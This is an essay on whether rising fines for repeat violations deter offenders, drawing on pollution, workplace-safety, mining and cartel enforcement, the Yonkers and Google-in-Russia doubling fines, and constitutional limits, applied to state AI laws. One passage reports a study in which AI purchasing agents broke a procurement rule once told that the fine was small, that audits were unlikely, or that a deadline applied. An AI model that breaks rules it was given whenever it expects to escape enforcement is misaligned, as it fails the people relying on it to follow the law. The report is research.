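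Higher fines do least to prevent repeat offences when the cause is unclear rules. Kluin and colleagues suggest that the pattern of offences can help identify this cause. A company that keeps breaking one rule may lack the expertise to follow it, while a company that breaks many different rules more likely has a problem with its culture or management. Only one study in the review, Baucus and Near (1991), compared the causes of different kinds of offence. It found that the causes were mostly the same, which points towards culture and management, but its data end in 1983.

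If a developer misreads a vague duty, such as the ban on "materially" misleading statements about risk, a court ruling that explains the duty will help more than tripling the fine. But most of what the FTC alleged against Facebook in 2019 did not depend on vague terms in its 2012 order, such as what makes a privacy programme "reasonable". If Facebook promised in 2014 to stop sharing the data of users' friends and was still sharing it in 2018, a clearer rule would not have helped.

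## Have rising penalties reduced repeat violations?

Rising penalties have probably reduced repeat violations where authorities also inspect repeat offenders more often. American air pollution enforcement does both, and it seems to prevent far more pollution than equal fines with the same total would. There is much less evidence that a higher second fine works on its own, and in a laboratory experiment it worked less well than a higher first fine.

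### Air pollution in the United States

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates that if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly but collected the same total in fines, the damage from air pollution would rise by 164 percent. To keep pollution at its current level, the EPA would have to collect 519 percent more in fines.

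The EPA and the state agencies that do much of its enforcement sort industrial plants into three groups: plants in compliance, regular violators and "high priority violators". A regular violator has an unresolved violation. A plant with a serious or repeated violation can become a high priority violator. From 2007 to 2013, the period the researchers studied, the EPA had fifteen criteria for high priority violators. Some were clear, such as failing to obtain a required permit, but others left room for judgement, and one covered any violation by a "chronic or recalcitrant violator". A plant leaves this group only after it has fixed every outstanding violation, including the minor ones.

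In the working-paper version, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018) describe the case of a Texas oil refinery. In 2011 a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals, and the refinery became a high-priority violator. A year later it had a small release much like several earlier ones, but the fine was twice as large. More releases and higher fines followed until the refinery had invested twice in pollution control, and in 2013 it returned to normal scrutiny.

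| Status of plant | Chance of an inspection each quarter | Average fine each quarter | Chance of a new violation each quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | 0.3% |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 | 3.2% |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 9.3% |

The averages include quarters without a fine. Plants in the top group also commit more violations, and perhaps worse ones, so the table overstates how much the EPA charges for a bad record alone.

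The researchers had records for 107,705 plants but no comparable group outside the system, so they modeled how a plant decides whether to invest in pollution control. In the model, a plant with a violation makes this choice each quarter. Investing is expensive, but it gives the plant a good chance of escaping further fines and inspections. About half of the high priority violators that invested were back in compliance a quarter later. The researchers estimated from the records how regulators treat a plant in each situation, then found the costs that best explained when plants invested. For the largest group of plants, an investment was about as costly as a $450,000 fine.

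With those costs, they could simulate other policies. These are the working paper's results, which differ slightly from the published ones.

| Policy | Share of plants that are high priority violators | Average fine per plant each quarter | Pollution damage per plant each quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 1.3% | $300 | $1.51 million |
| Equal fines for all violators, same total fines | 30.1% | $300 | $3.97 million |
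| Equal fines for all violators, same pollution | 2.7% | $1,900 | $1.51 million |
| Double fines for high priority violators | 1.0% | $350 | $1.47 million |
| Fines equal to the pollution damage | 1.7% | $54,760 | $1.31 million |

By a rough calculation, equal fines do so badly when total fines stay the same because each violator's fine is too small to make most plants invest in fixing the problem. A high priority violator that never fixed its problem would pay about $8,050 a quarter. At the model's discount rate of 5 percent a year, those payments are worth about $630,000 today, so it makes sense to invest $450,000 to avoid them. With equal fines, nearly a third of all plants would be violators, and each would pay only about $920 a quarter. Those payments are worth $72,000 today, and few plants would spend $450,000 to avoid them.

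The 164 percent figure comes from a model and is fairly uncertain. The standard error on the $3.97 million is about $1 million, so the true figure could plausibly be from $2 million to $6 million. The result also depends on allowing costs to differ between plants. In a simpler version where all plants have the same costs, ending the escalation raises pollution damage by only 21 percent, which is too small for the researchers to distinguish from no change. The version with different costs fits the data better, because some plants invest repeatedly while others rarely do.

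The simulation also keeps the more frequent inspections of high priority violators and removes only the higher fines and the label's other burdens. The result therefore measures what higher fines add when regulators already watch bad plants closely. New York's AI law doesn't provide for that closer monitoring, so the same gain seems unlikely there.

Making the fines rise more steeply adds little, since doubling them for high priority violators reduces pollution damage by less than 3 percent. Setting each fine equal to the damage caused, so that it depends much less on the plant's record, reduces damage by 13 percent but makes the average fine about 180 times higher. This fits deterrence theory, which suggests that escalation is useful mainly when the authorities are unwilling to charge a high fine from the start.

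The comparison with AI developers works best for violations that a company can fix with a single investment. A developer that keeps missing deadlines for risk reports could hire a compliance team, much as the refinery bought better monitoring equipment, and would then miss fewer deadlines for years. But a single investment cannot remove the temptation to release a model before finishing the tests, because that temptation recurs with every launch.

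The system also needs regulators to enforce it. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an advocacy group that wants stricter enforcement, found that 697 facilities had high priority violations more than 34 months old in January 2026. Only 12 percent of facilities with air pollution violations had faced any enforcement action in the previous year. Even when the EPA does impose a fine, it is often too low to make breaking the law unprofitable. *Profiting from Pollution*, which covers civil cases against factories and other fixed sources under the same law, finds that violators still profited after the fine in 36 percent of cases, and in almost all of the large cases. A developer that gains tens of millions of dollars from an early release would be in the same position as the polluters in those large cases.

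### Water pollution and the cost of carrying out a threat

Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about where a regulator should direct its next fine. They followed 1,001 large industrial facilities in 29 states from 2000 to 2006 and found that a little extra punishment prevents ten times as many water pollution violations if regulators aim it at facilities that rarely offend.

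The main reason is the cost of carrying out threats. Suppose a state threatens two factories with a $10,000 fine for each violation. One breaks the rules once in ten years and the other twice a year. To keep both threats credible over the decade, the state has to fine the first factory once and the second twenty times. Every fine takes staff time, negotiation and perhaps a court case, so threatening the frequent offender costs the state twenty times as much.

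Shimshack and Ward measured how facilities respond to fines by looking at how strict each state had recently been with other facilities. A factory that sees its neighbours fined has reason to expect the same treatment, even if its own conduct hasn't changed. When the expected penalty rose by 10 percent, violations fell by about 1.5 to 2 percent among infrequent violators and by 0.8 to 1 percent among frequent ones. Frequent violators still had the larger drop in the number of violations, because they started with many more. But the extra cost of punishing them outweighed that larger drop, since regulators were already fining them about six times as much per violation.

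Both pollution studies can be right, because they address different questions. Blundell and colleagues ask what would happen without any escalation, while Shimshack and Ward ask whether regulators should escalate more than they do. Blundell and colleagues also find little benefit from steeper escalation. Shimshack and Ward probably underestimate the value of escalation, though, because their model treats each facility as permanently a frequent or infrequent violator, so no facility behaves better to avoid joining the group that regulators punish more.

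The point about costs applies fairly well to AI developers. Suing a developer is expensive whatever the fine, but threatening one that nearly always complies costs the state almost nothing, because the state rarely has to sue. New York might therefore get more compliance for the same spending by raising its $1 million cap for a first violation than by raising its $3 million cap for later ones. But this works only if developers believe the threat, and no state has yet carried one out.

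### Workplace safety

American workplace law raises maximum fines for repeat violations much more steeply than the AI laws do. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can fine an employer up to $16,550 for a serious violation in 2026 and up to $165,514 for a repeat, according to FastDOL's *How OSHA actually calculates penalties*. That is a tenfold increase, compared with threefold under the AI laws in New York and Illinois.

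Since 2010 OSHA has also run a Severe Violator Enforcement Program. An employer enters it after, for example, a worker's death that involved a wilful or repeated violation, or two or more wilful or repeated violations of the most serious kind without a death. OSHA must then attempt a follow-up inspection, may inspect the employer's other sites, and names the employer on a public list.

OSHA's *Severe Violator Enforcement Program White Paper* (2013) reviews the first 191 cases. By February 2012, inspectors had completed 39 follow-up inspections and found no violations bad enough for a new severe violator case. This is weak evidence that the programme works, though OSHA took it as a good sign. OSHA didn't compare these employers with similar ones outside the programme. Inspectors also gave up on 56 other follow-ups, nearly all at construction companies, mostly because the site had closed or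 the work had ended, so the employers they could find may well have been the more responsible ones.

Later evaluations have not settled the matter. The trade magazine ISHN reported that OSHA had no comprehensive assessment of the programme, and quoted MIT professor Thomas Kochan as saying that there "hasn't been a really good objective evaluation".

Heavier penalties can slow enforcement down. In OSHA's figures, employers contested 44 percent of the severe violator cases, compared with 8 percent of OSHA cases nationally, and OSHA could not carry out the follow-up inspection until the dispute was over. Employers with more than 250 workers contested 24 of their 33 cases at some point, or 73 percent, compared with 43 percent for employers with 25 workers or fewer. An AI developer would probably contest almost every repeat violation, because it has far more money for lawyers than most of these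 companies and a second finding would damage its reputation more than a small builder's.

OSHA has since changed how employers leave the programme. Claims Journal's *U.S. DOL Expands OSHA’s Severe Violator Enforcement Program* (2022) reports that an employer can leave three years after OSHA verifies that it has fixed the hazards, or after two if it agrees to a settlement with a proper safety management system. Previously, the three years could run from the date of the final order. The new rule gives employers a reason to fix hazards quickly, and the AI laws could offer a similar incentive to developers that improve their procedures after a first violation.

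### Mines that ignored higher fines

A study of American mines suggests that inspections may matter more than the size of the fine. Regulators set each fine using a points formula based partly on the mine's history, including how often it has broken the same rule in the past 15 months. They raised the fines in April 2007. In October they announced that they would carry out every inspection the law required, which they had previously failed to do.

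Gmeiner and Gmeiner (2022), in *Regulation Enforcement*, found that accidents did not fall after the fines went up. After inspections increased, accidents fell by about 40 percent at surface mines and 20 percent at underground mines. Only mines whose local office had increased inspections by more than the median became safer, so the improvement is unlikely to have been an industry-wide reaction to something else, such as a disaster in Utah that August that killed nine people.

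This is only a partial test of escalation. The 2007 change raised fines generally, so it doesn't isolate the effect of fining repeat violations more heavily. Mines also had only six months to react to the higher fines before inspections increased, and the two may work best together. Gmeiner and Gmeiner suggest that the fines may still have been too small to matter, or that mines treated them as a fee for breaking the rules.

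The mine operators responded to a higher chance of a fine but not to a higher fine, although both raise the expected cost of a violation. If AI developers behave the same way, Illinois's yearly audits could do more to prevent repeat violations than its penalties of up to $3 million.

### Repeat fines for cartels

The European Union has a steeper schedule for price fixing. Under its 2006 guidelines on fines, the European Commission can add up to 100 percent of the basic fine for each similar earlier infringement. A company with a basic fine of €200 million and two such infringements could be fined €600 million, though the total is capped at 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

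Price-fixing resembles the violations that matter most in AI, because the companies are large and the gains can be huge. But cartels operate in secret, so counts of repeat offenders are too unreliable to show whether raising fines for repeat offences works. The 2006 guidelines also raised fines for first offences, which might explain any later drop in offending.

The Commission's leniency policy also makes it harder to tell whether higher fines reduce repeat offending. The first member of a cartel to confess can escape the fine entirely, even if it has offended before. Higher fines for repeat offenders therefore give them more reason to confess, which exposes more cartels and raises the recorded rate of repeat offending. AI developers that break a disclosure rule usually do so alone, so they have no partner who might confess first. The closest equivalent is an employee who reports the violation.

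### Students and drunk drivers

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of rising or falling fines from everything else a regulator does. In *Penalty Structures and Deterrence in a Two-Stage Model*, Emons, Anderson and colleagues found that fines that fell from the first offence to the second deterred more than fines that rose, as the theory predicted.

The published version of *Penalty Structures And Deterrence In A Two‐Stage Model* uses the same reasoning as the earlier two-year example with fines of 20 and 60. In both, a low first fine makes it worthwhile to offend and to keep offending until caught.

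That result is a reason for concern about New York's schedule, which also starts with a fine too low to deter the most profitable violations. But a two-stage experiment omits much of what could make escalation useful in regulating AI developers, such as honest mistakes and many years of dealing with the same regulator.

Some of the most convincing evidence that harsher treatment reduces reoffending comes from research on drunk driving. In a 2015 study that Gmeiner and Gmeiner summarise, the economist Benjamin Hansen compared drivers whose breath tests were just above the legal alcohol limit with those just below it. A driver at 0.081 is probably very similar to one at 0.079, but only the first is over the limit. Drivers just above the limit were 17 percent less likely to reoffend.

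A driver who is over the limit is punished now and faces a harsher penalty next time, so the 17 percent combines the two effects. The first punishment may have frightened the driver, or losing a licence may have kept the driver off the road for a while. The study is good evidence that the penalties together reduce repeat offences, but weaker evidence that the higher second penalty does so on its own.

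A drunk driver personally loses the licence and goes to jail, and can prevent a repeat by taking a taxi. But a fine on an AI developer may cost its managers almost nothing, and the company could earn, say, $50 million from the violation, while a drunk driver has no comparable profit to gain. The drunk-driving result would apply better to a penalty on a named executive who had personally certified a false statement.

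### When a small fine works like a price

A small first fine could make violations more common. In 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published a study of ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents at those six roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about making the staff wait, and now felt that they were paying for a service. Another possibility is that parents learned from the fine how little would happen if they were late. Before, they might have worried that the centre would refuse to keep their child, and the fine gave them reason to think the centre would only charge them a little money.

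The study of ten day-care centres supports only limited conclusions. The fine was very small, and a fine of several hundred dollars would surely have brought most parents back on time. The centres also charged the same amount every time, so the study did not test a rising fine. A rising fine might have avoided some of the problem, because parents would find it hard to think of lateness as an ordinary service if they knew the next late pickup would cost ten times as much.

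The second explanation is more relevant to AI developers, because guilt towards the staff has no obvious counterpart in a company with a large legal department, which will compare costs and benefits whether or not there is a fine. Several developers published safety promises before any law required them to, and could only guess what would happen if they broke one. Under California's law, they now know that part of the consequence is a fine of at most $1 million. An executive who wants to release a model early can weigh that amount against the expected benefit, and a colleague who objects has to argue that the real cost would be much higher. A higher fine for the second violation helps the colleague's case a little, but a high first fine would help more.

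*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) looked for the day-care effect in twelve language models acting as purchasing assistants at a simulated company. Each model had to choose a supplier of printer toner. An environmental rule required certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

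When the instructions stated the rule as a command and didn't mention a fine, ten of the twelve models always chose a certified supplier. After the researchers added that a violation carried a $2,400 fine and that an audit was unlikely, compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 percent for its Gemma 4. Five models still complied every time. Compliance fell for several others by amounts that could easily be chance, since the researchers ran each test only 25 times. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, Gemini 3 Flash returned to full compliance.

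Okamoto and colleagues see this as the day-care effect in machines, but ordinary deterrence could explain much of it. The added text stated both the size of the fine and that the company would probably get away with a violation. A model that had assumed strict enforcement would have good reason to change its decision. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to mention the fine but not the chance of an audit.

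News of a fine against another company greatly increased compliance. When the rule was worded less strictly and the fine was small, compliance by xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast rose from 8 to 92 percent after the researchers told it that a similar company had been fined. Under the same rule and fine, a deadline reduced compliance to 9 percent or less in all twelve models.

These results are about AI agents, not the companies that build them. None of the models had a record of earlier fines, so the experiment didn't test escalation. The results would matter for a developer's own compliance mainly if the developer let such agents make decisions about legal duties. In that case, the developer should be careful about telling the agents that a rule is weakly enforced.

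### Could a state tell whether its schedule works?

The pollution studies had hundreds or thousands of facilities to compare. The state AI laws cover perhaps eight companies, too few to measure the effect of the higher second fine in the same way.

Suppose that five developers each have one violation on record, and that under a flat fine each would have a 40 percent chance of a second within three years. On average, two would reoffend. If a higher fine halved that chance, the average would fall to one. But if the higher fine had no effect, there would still be a 34 percent chance that at most one reoffended. A single repeat violation in three years therefore would not show whether the higher fine had worked.

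With so few companies, a state would learn more by looking closely at each one. After a first sanction, the attorney general could check whether the developer had hired more people to run safety tests and whether it had ever delayed a launch to finish one. If neither its staffing nor its release schedule had changed, the state would have good reason to doubt that the threat of a $3 million fine was having any effect, even if it had found no second violation.

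## What happens when a fine doubles each time?

A fine that starts at $1 million and doubles with every sanction would eventually deter almost any violation, but a developer that gains $100 million from each violation would commit about sixteen before the fine deterred it. A fine works much faster when a court doubles it daily over a single refusal to comply, as a judge did against the city of Yonkers in 1988. Doubling can also fail completely, as it did when Russian courts kept doubling their fines on Google until the total exceeded the size of the world economy and collected almost none of it.

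### How many sanctions it takes

Suppose that a developer looks only at the next fine. If the first fine is F_1 and the ratio is r, it complies once the expected cost of the nth fine reaches its gain, b:

p × F_1 × r^(n−1) ≥ b

Dividing both sides by p × F_1 and taking logarithms gives the number of the first fine that deters:

n ≥ 1 + ln(b / (p × F_1)) / ln r

If releasing a model a week early gains a developer $100 million, the top of the earlier estimates, and the probability of sanction is 50 percent, the fine must reach $200 million for the expected penalty to match the gain. If the first fine is $1 million and each later fine doubles, the eighth is $128 million and the ninth, at $256 million, is the first above $200 million.

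In this formula, n is the number of sanctions. The state catches half the violations, so the developer has committed sixteen on average by the time it has paid eight fines.

| Schedule | First fine that deters | Size of that fine | Fines already paid | Violations already committed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat $1 million | None | – | – | – |
| $1 million, then $3 million | None | – | – | – |
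| Doubling from $1 million | Ninth | $256 million | $255 million | 16 |
| Tripling from $1 million | Sixth | $243 million | $121 million | 10 |
| Tenfold from $1 million | Fourth | $1 billion | $111 million | 6 |
| 3% of $50 billion revenue | First | $1.5 billion | None | 0 |

Under the doubling schedule, the developer earns $1.6 billion from its sixteen violations and pays $255 million in fines, so it is about $1.3 billion ahead when it stops. Under the tenfold schedule, it is still $489 million ahead. The 3 percent fine prevents the first violation, provided the developer expects to pay the maximum.

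Multiplying the fine works even if legislators are badly wrong about b and p. If each violation were worth $1 billion instead of $100 million, doubling would start to deter the developer at the twelfth fine instead of the ninth. A flat fine of $200 million, which is exactly right for the smaller gain, would never deter a developer gaining $1 billion.

The same arithmetic limits what a higher first fine can do. If fines start at $10 million, the sixth fine is the first large enough to deter, instead of the ninth. Raising the probability of sanction from 50 to 100 percent removes only one step, but the developer would reach the deterrent fine after seven violations instead of sixteen, because the state would punish every violation.

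Planning ahead makes no difference if every violation is worth the same, as Endres and Rundshagen showed, but it matters when the gains vary. Suppose a developer expects five big launches, each worth $100 million if it breaks the rules, and could save $2 million today by skipping a smaller evaluation. The expected fine for skipping the evaluation is only $500,000, so a short-sighted developer skips it. But over the five launches, a developer with a clean record will pay an average of $6.6 million in fines, and one with a single earlier sanction will pay $13.2 million. Skipping the evaluation therefore has a 50 percent chance of adding $6.6 million to the later fines, which raises its expected cost to $3.8 million. A developer that plans ahead runs the evaluation but still breaks the rules at all five launches.

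The schedule also depends on how quickly the state can bring cases. The Federal Trade Commission took action against Facebook in 2011, 2019 and 2023, an average of six years apart. At that pace, the ninth action would come in 2059.

### Yonkers pays by the day

Yonkers is a city of almost 200,000 people just north of New York City. In 1985 a federal judge, Leonard Sand, found that it had deliberately segregated its housing and schools by race. In January 1988 the city council agreed to a settlement that required new zoning and tax rules to encourage builders to put subsidised homes in white neighbourhoods. Residents protested, and the council refused to pass the rules.

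On July 26 Sand gave the council until August 1 to comply. Under his order, as described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Spallone v. United States* (1990), the city would pay $100 for the first day of defiance, and the fine would double each day after that. Councilmembers in contempt would pay $500 a day, and would go to jail if the defiance lasted until August 10.

The council voted 4 to 3 against the plan, and the city, which had an annual budget of $337 million, began to incur fines. It had paid only $12,700 when an appeal suspended them after a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Crippling Fines to Resume*. But in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Spallone v. U.S.* order of September 1, Justice Thurgood Marshall noted that the doubling would bring the total to more than $1 million after two weeks and more than $26 billion after four.

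The appeals court upheld the fines against the city but capped them at $1 million a day from day 15, a limit it thought reasonable for a city with that budget. The Supreme Court then refused to suspend the fines any longer, and they resumed on September 2 at $12,800. The city manager estimated that the fines could put Yonkers out of business in about 75 days. Within a week, the city's emergency financial plan required it to close libraries and parks, cut rubbish collection and lay off 447 workers.

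The daily fine reached $819,200 on Thursday, September 8, and was due to hit the cap on Friday. At about 1:30 a.m. on Saturday, two of the four opponents changed their votes, and the plan passed 5 to 2. (Court records give the date of the vote as September 9.) One of the two, Nicholas Longo, admitted that the council had thought of the fines "in the abstract" (European Stars and Stripes, 1988).

Accounts of the cost differ. The newspaper put the fines at $1.6 million, which is consistent with fourteen days of doubling from $100, a total of $1,638,300. The U.S. government's *Brief For The United States In Opposition* gives the amount paid as roughly $820,000. That is almost exactly the fine for September 8, the last day, so the brief may give that day's fine instead of the total.

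Sand had already threatened an identical schedule of fines in January 1988, when the city was delaying another part of the housing plan, and the council gave in the same day. The threat in July failed, perhaps because the council still hoped to win on appeal. Snider (1988), in *Housing-Bias Decision in Yonkers May Hold Lesson for Other Cities*, also describes how heated local opposition had become by midsummer.

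The four councilmembers challenged their personal fines in the Supreme Court and won, five to four, in January 1990. Chief Justice William Rehnquist accepted the fines on the city but wrote that Sand should have tried those alone first, because a court must use the "least possible power adequate to the end proposed". He added that fining legislators personally would make them vote to protect their own money instead of their constituents' interests. Justice William Brennan dissented, arguing that the councilmembers were the real source of the defiance and that Sand knew them far better than the Supreme Court did.

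Rehnquist's worry about legislators doesn't apply to the executives of an AI company, who have no voters to represent. But under his other point, a judge would probably have to fine the company before fining its chief executive, unless the order named both. Fining the city was enough in Yonkers because closed libraries and layoffs put pressure on the council, even though the four opponents had paid only $3,500 each. A rich developer could pay $1 million a day for months without closing anything. The daily cap in Yonkers was about 0.3 percent of the city's annual budget, and the same share of $50 billion in annual revenue would be nearly $150 million a day.

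The fines secured a vote, but construction lagged. According to Brick by Brick's *desegregation timeline*, the first tenants of 200 public housing units did not move in until 1992, and another 800 planned homes were still on the drawing board years later. The parties settled the case in 2007, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Yonkers*. A doubling fine works best for an act that a court can define exactly and check at once, such as passing an ordinance or publishing a document. It is less useful for getting a reluctant organisation to do something well. For example, a developer threatened with a fine could run a careless evaluation and say that it had complied.

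Judges have also used doubling fines on technology companies. In 2023 a court ordered Twitter to hand over data from Donald Trump's account under a search warrant, with a fine for delay that started at $50,000 and doubled daily. Twitter finished three days late, and Pan (2023), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the resulting $350,000 fine. The court called this a "geometric sanctions schedule", as quoted by Law & Crime. Another week of delay would have brought the total to about $51 million.

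### Google's fines in Russia

Tsargrad is a Russian media company whose majority owner, Konstantin Malofeyev, has been under American and European sanctions since 2014. Google closed its YouTube channel in July 2020. Tsargrad sued in Moscow, and in April 2021 the court ordered Google to restore the account or pay 100,000 roubles (about £880) a day, with the daily amount doubling every week. An appeal court capped the total at one billion roubles for the first nine months, after which it could grow without limit. Other Russian broadcasters then won similar orders.

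Without that temporary cap, a fine on this schedule would exceed the world's annual output in about 34 weeks. In the English judgment *Google LLC & Anor v NAO Tsargard Media & Ors*, Henshaw (2025) records that some of the penalties had reached £1.85 octillion by May 2024, about 20 trillion times the world's GDP. A later estimate was £102 nonillion, or 102 followed by thirty zeros. Fortune (2024) calculated that Google, with an annual profit of $73.7 billion, would need quintillions of years to pay the sum.

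In 2022 Russian bailiffs seized more than £51 million from Google's Russian subsidiary, although Google said that less than £6.4 million was due at the time. The subsidiary became insolvent, and the broadcasters then tried to collect in nine other countries. In January 2025 the English court barred them from enforcing the judgments anywhere outside Russia, mainly because they had agreed to settle disputes with Google in England. WorldECR's *Google wins UK ban on Russian media’s overseas enforcement drive* (2025) quotes the judge calling the sums "extravagant, indeed other-worldly".

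Doubling a fine adds pressure only until the fine exceeds everything a court can seize. Yonkers would have had to dismiss more staff to pay its first $1 million daily fine. Google, by contrast, had already lost its Russian assets and ended most of its business in Russia, so it had little reason to care whether it owed a quadrillion dollars or a nonillion.

Google also faced conflicting laws. It restored the channel within Russia for a time, then closed it again in September 2023 to comply with European sanctions. Yonkers, which faced no such conflict, argued that it couldn't control its own councilmembers, but the courts rejected this because the council was the city's government.

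Kulkov and Ivanova report in *Russian court imposes anti-arbitration injunction on Google Ireland Ltd* that, in a later dispute, a Moscow court threatened Google Ireland with a single penalty of about $800 million if it continued an arbitration abroad. That is still a huge sum, but Google could pay it.

### One refusal or nine violations

Yonkers and Twitter each faced a coercive fine for one continuing refusal. In each case, a judge had already found a breach and was monitoring compliance daily, so the probability of a sanction was close to 100 percent. Both could stop the fine at any time by complying. Each doubling gave them another reason to do so, and the state didn't have to detect or prove anything new.

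A schedule that doubles with each separate violation lacks most of these advantages. If a developer makes a false statement about risk in March and releases an untested model in October, the state has to discover and prove both. By the time the court sets the second fine, the release has already happened, and the developer can't reduce the fine by behaving well. It can only influence the developer's next decision, perhaps years later.

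Some AI violations resemble the refusal in Yonkers. A developer that won't publish its safety framework, register with the state or give a regulator access to a model is in breach every day until it complies. Suppose a court ordered a developer to publish a missing report and charged $1,000 for the first day of refusal, doubling daily. The fine would be $512,000 on the tenth day and $524 million on the twentieth. If silence were worth $1 million a day to the developer, it would publish on the eleventh day, when the fine passed that amount. The doubling schedule for separate violations might take decades to reach $1 million.

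The judge would need to set the deadline carefully. A developer can publish a finished report in an afternoon, but a serious evaluation may take ten weeks. If the fine started at $1,000 when the court ordered the evaluation and doubled each day, the total would exceed the world's annual economic output by day 37, however hard the developer worked. The fine should start only after the developer has had enough time to do the work, and it should be capped at an amount the developer can pay.

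A court can also turn some past violations into continuing ones. If a developer released a model without a promised test, the court could order it to withdraw the model until it had run the test, and double the fine for each day it disobeyed. But the court couldn't use a coercive fine to take back the customers the developer had already won by releasing early. To deter an early release, the penalty must be large enough, and the developer must expect it before releasing the model.

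### What courts would allow

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits excessive fines. In the leading case, *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without filing the required report. The money was legally his, and he was taking it abroad to repay a lawful debt. The government wanted to keep all of it, but the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the forfeiture would be "grossly disproportional" to the offence. The sentencing guidelines allowed a fine of at most $5,000, and his failure to report had harmed the government only by depriving it of information.

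Suppose a developer with eight earlier sanctions files a harmless quarterly summary late. The eighth doubling makes the fine $256 million. The developer's lawyers would certainly cite *Bajakajian*. They could add that skipping a report saves at most about $200,000, so at a 50 percent probability of sanction, a fine of $400,000 would be enough to deter it, and the actual fine is 640 times that amount.

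The state could reasonably reply that the "gross disproportion" test comes from cases about prison sentences, in which the Supreme Court has let states punish repeat offenders very heavily. In *Ewing v. California* (2003), the Court upheld a sentence of 25 years to life for a man who stole three golf clubs, because he had a long criminal record. The state could also argue that a ninth violation is worse than a first and that the legislature announced the fines in advance. And because disclosure laws exist to get information, losing it is a more serious harm than it was in *Bajakajian*.

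The Supreme Court has never decided whether the clause protects companies. Colorado's highest court ruled in 2019 that it does, in a case about a motel company that owed $841,200 in daily fines for not insuring its workers. The court also held that judges should compare each day's fine with that day's offence instead of looking only at the total. Under that approach, a flat daily penalty is fairly safe however large the total becomes, but a doubling schedule is much more vulnerable because the ninth fine is $256 million for a single offence.

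A fine of this size for a harmless late summary would probably fail. If the developer had withheld a report showing that its model could help someone build a weapon, the same fine would have a good chance of surviving.

In the Yonkers case, the appeals court held that the ban on excessive fines doesn't apply to coercive fines, which are meant to secure obedience to a court order. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (1993) ruled the same way on witnesses who refused to testify before a grand jury, because they could avoid the payments by testifying. Even so, the court in Yonkers capped the fines based on the city's budget, and a judge would probably do the same for a developer.

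A state can't get around the ban by labelling every fine coercive. In *United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), a Virginia judge had ordered a striking union not to block roads, use violence or exceed limits on pickets. After finding 72 violations, the judge said future ones would be fined $100,000 each if violent and $20,000 if not. The judge later found more than 400 further violations and, without a jury, imposed over $64 million in what the court called "coercive, civil fines", according to PastPaperHero's *Int’l Union, United Mine Workers of Am. v. Bagwell*. About $52 million of this was to go to the state and two counties.

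The Supreme Court threw out the $52 million in fines. Announcing the amounts in advance did not make the fines coercive, because the union could do nothing to avoid a fine once it had committed a violation. Under the resulting rule, as summarised in Chan Robles' *Constitution of the USA*, a court must use criminal procedure to fine someone for breaching a complex injunction, unless the fine compensates a victim. For a large fine, that generally means a jury and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judge Newman, who also wrote the Yonkers appeal ruling, recalled an earlier decision that set the threshold for a large fine at $100,000 in criminal contempt cases.

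*Bagwell* concerns contempt of court, so it wouldn't stop New York from suing under its AI law nine times and asking for a higher civil penalty each time. The case would matter if, after the first violation, a judge ordered a developer to "follow its safety framework" and set doubling fines for every future breach. A framework has many duties, and the breaches would be separate past acts, much like the union's. The state would probably need a criminal trial to get the $256 million fine. If the order only required the developer to publish one missing report, the judge could keep doubling the fine without a jury.

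European law requires proportionality more directly. Under Article 49(3) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a penalty must not be disproportionate to the offence, and the AI Act requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". For a company with revenue of $50 billion, a $256 million fine would fit under the 3 percent cap, but the twelfth fine in the schedule, at $2 billion, would exceed it. The Court of Justice can also reduce any fine that the Commission imposes under these rules, even one below the cap.

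A schedule based only on the number of violations would have trouble there. In 2017 the court ruled against a Hungarian law that charged lorry operators the same fine for every breach of certain toll rules, however minor. A schedule that automatically charged $256 million for a ninth breach, whether it was a late form or a concealed danger, would have the same fault on a far larger scale. The Commission's rules for cartels are much gentler. After eight earlier infringements, they allow a basic fine to rise to at most nine times its original size, while eight doublings raise it to 256 times.

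## Can a fine grow beyond what a developer can pay?

A fine can grow beyond what a developer can pay, but the excess has no deterrent effect. Current fines are far below what the largest developers can pay. The damage from an AI catastrophe, however, could exceed the value of even the largest developer, and fines can reduce that risk only by making developers more careful beforehand.

### The judgment-proof problem

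*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) begins with a person who has $30,000 and causes $100,000 of damage. The person can lose only $30,000, so the threat of owing $100,000 has no more effect than the threat of owing $30,000. Economists call such a person judgment-proof. A company can be judgment-proof too, since a firm worth $10 billion can lose only $10 billion when it is fined $50 billion. If the probability of sanction is 10 percent, the firm's expected penalty is $1 billion instead of $5 billion, and raising the fine to $100 billion would not increase it.

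The condition for compliance becomes

b < p × min(F, W)

where W is everything the firm can lose. No fine, however large, can deter a violation worth more than p × W. For the $10 billion firm, that limit is $1 billion if p is 10 percent and only $100 million if p is 1 percent. Past the limit, the state has to catch more violations or threaten something other than money.

A fine that doubles with each violation also uses up the wealth that makes the next fine a threat. If fines start at $1 million, a firm with $10 billion and no new income can pay thirteen of them, the last for $4.1 billion, and have $1.8 billion left. The fourteenth fine is $8.2 billion, but the firm can lose only $1.8 billion, so the threat is less than half as large as it was for the thirteenth.

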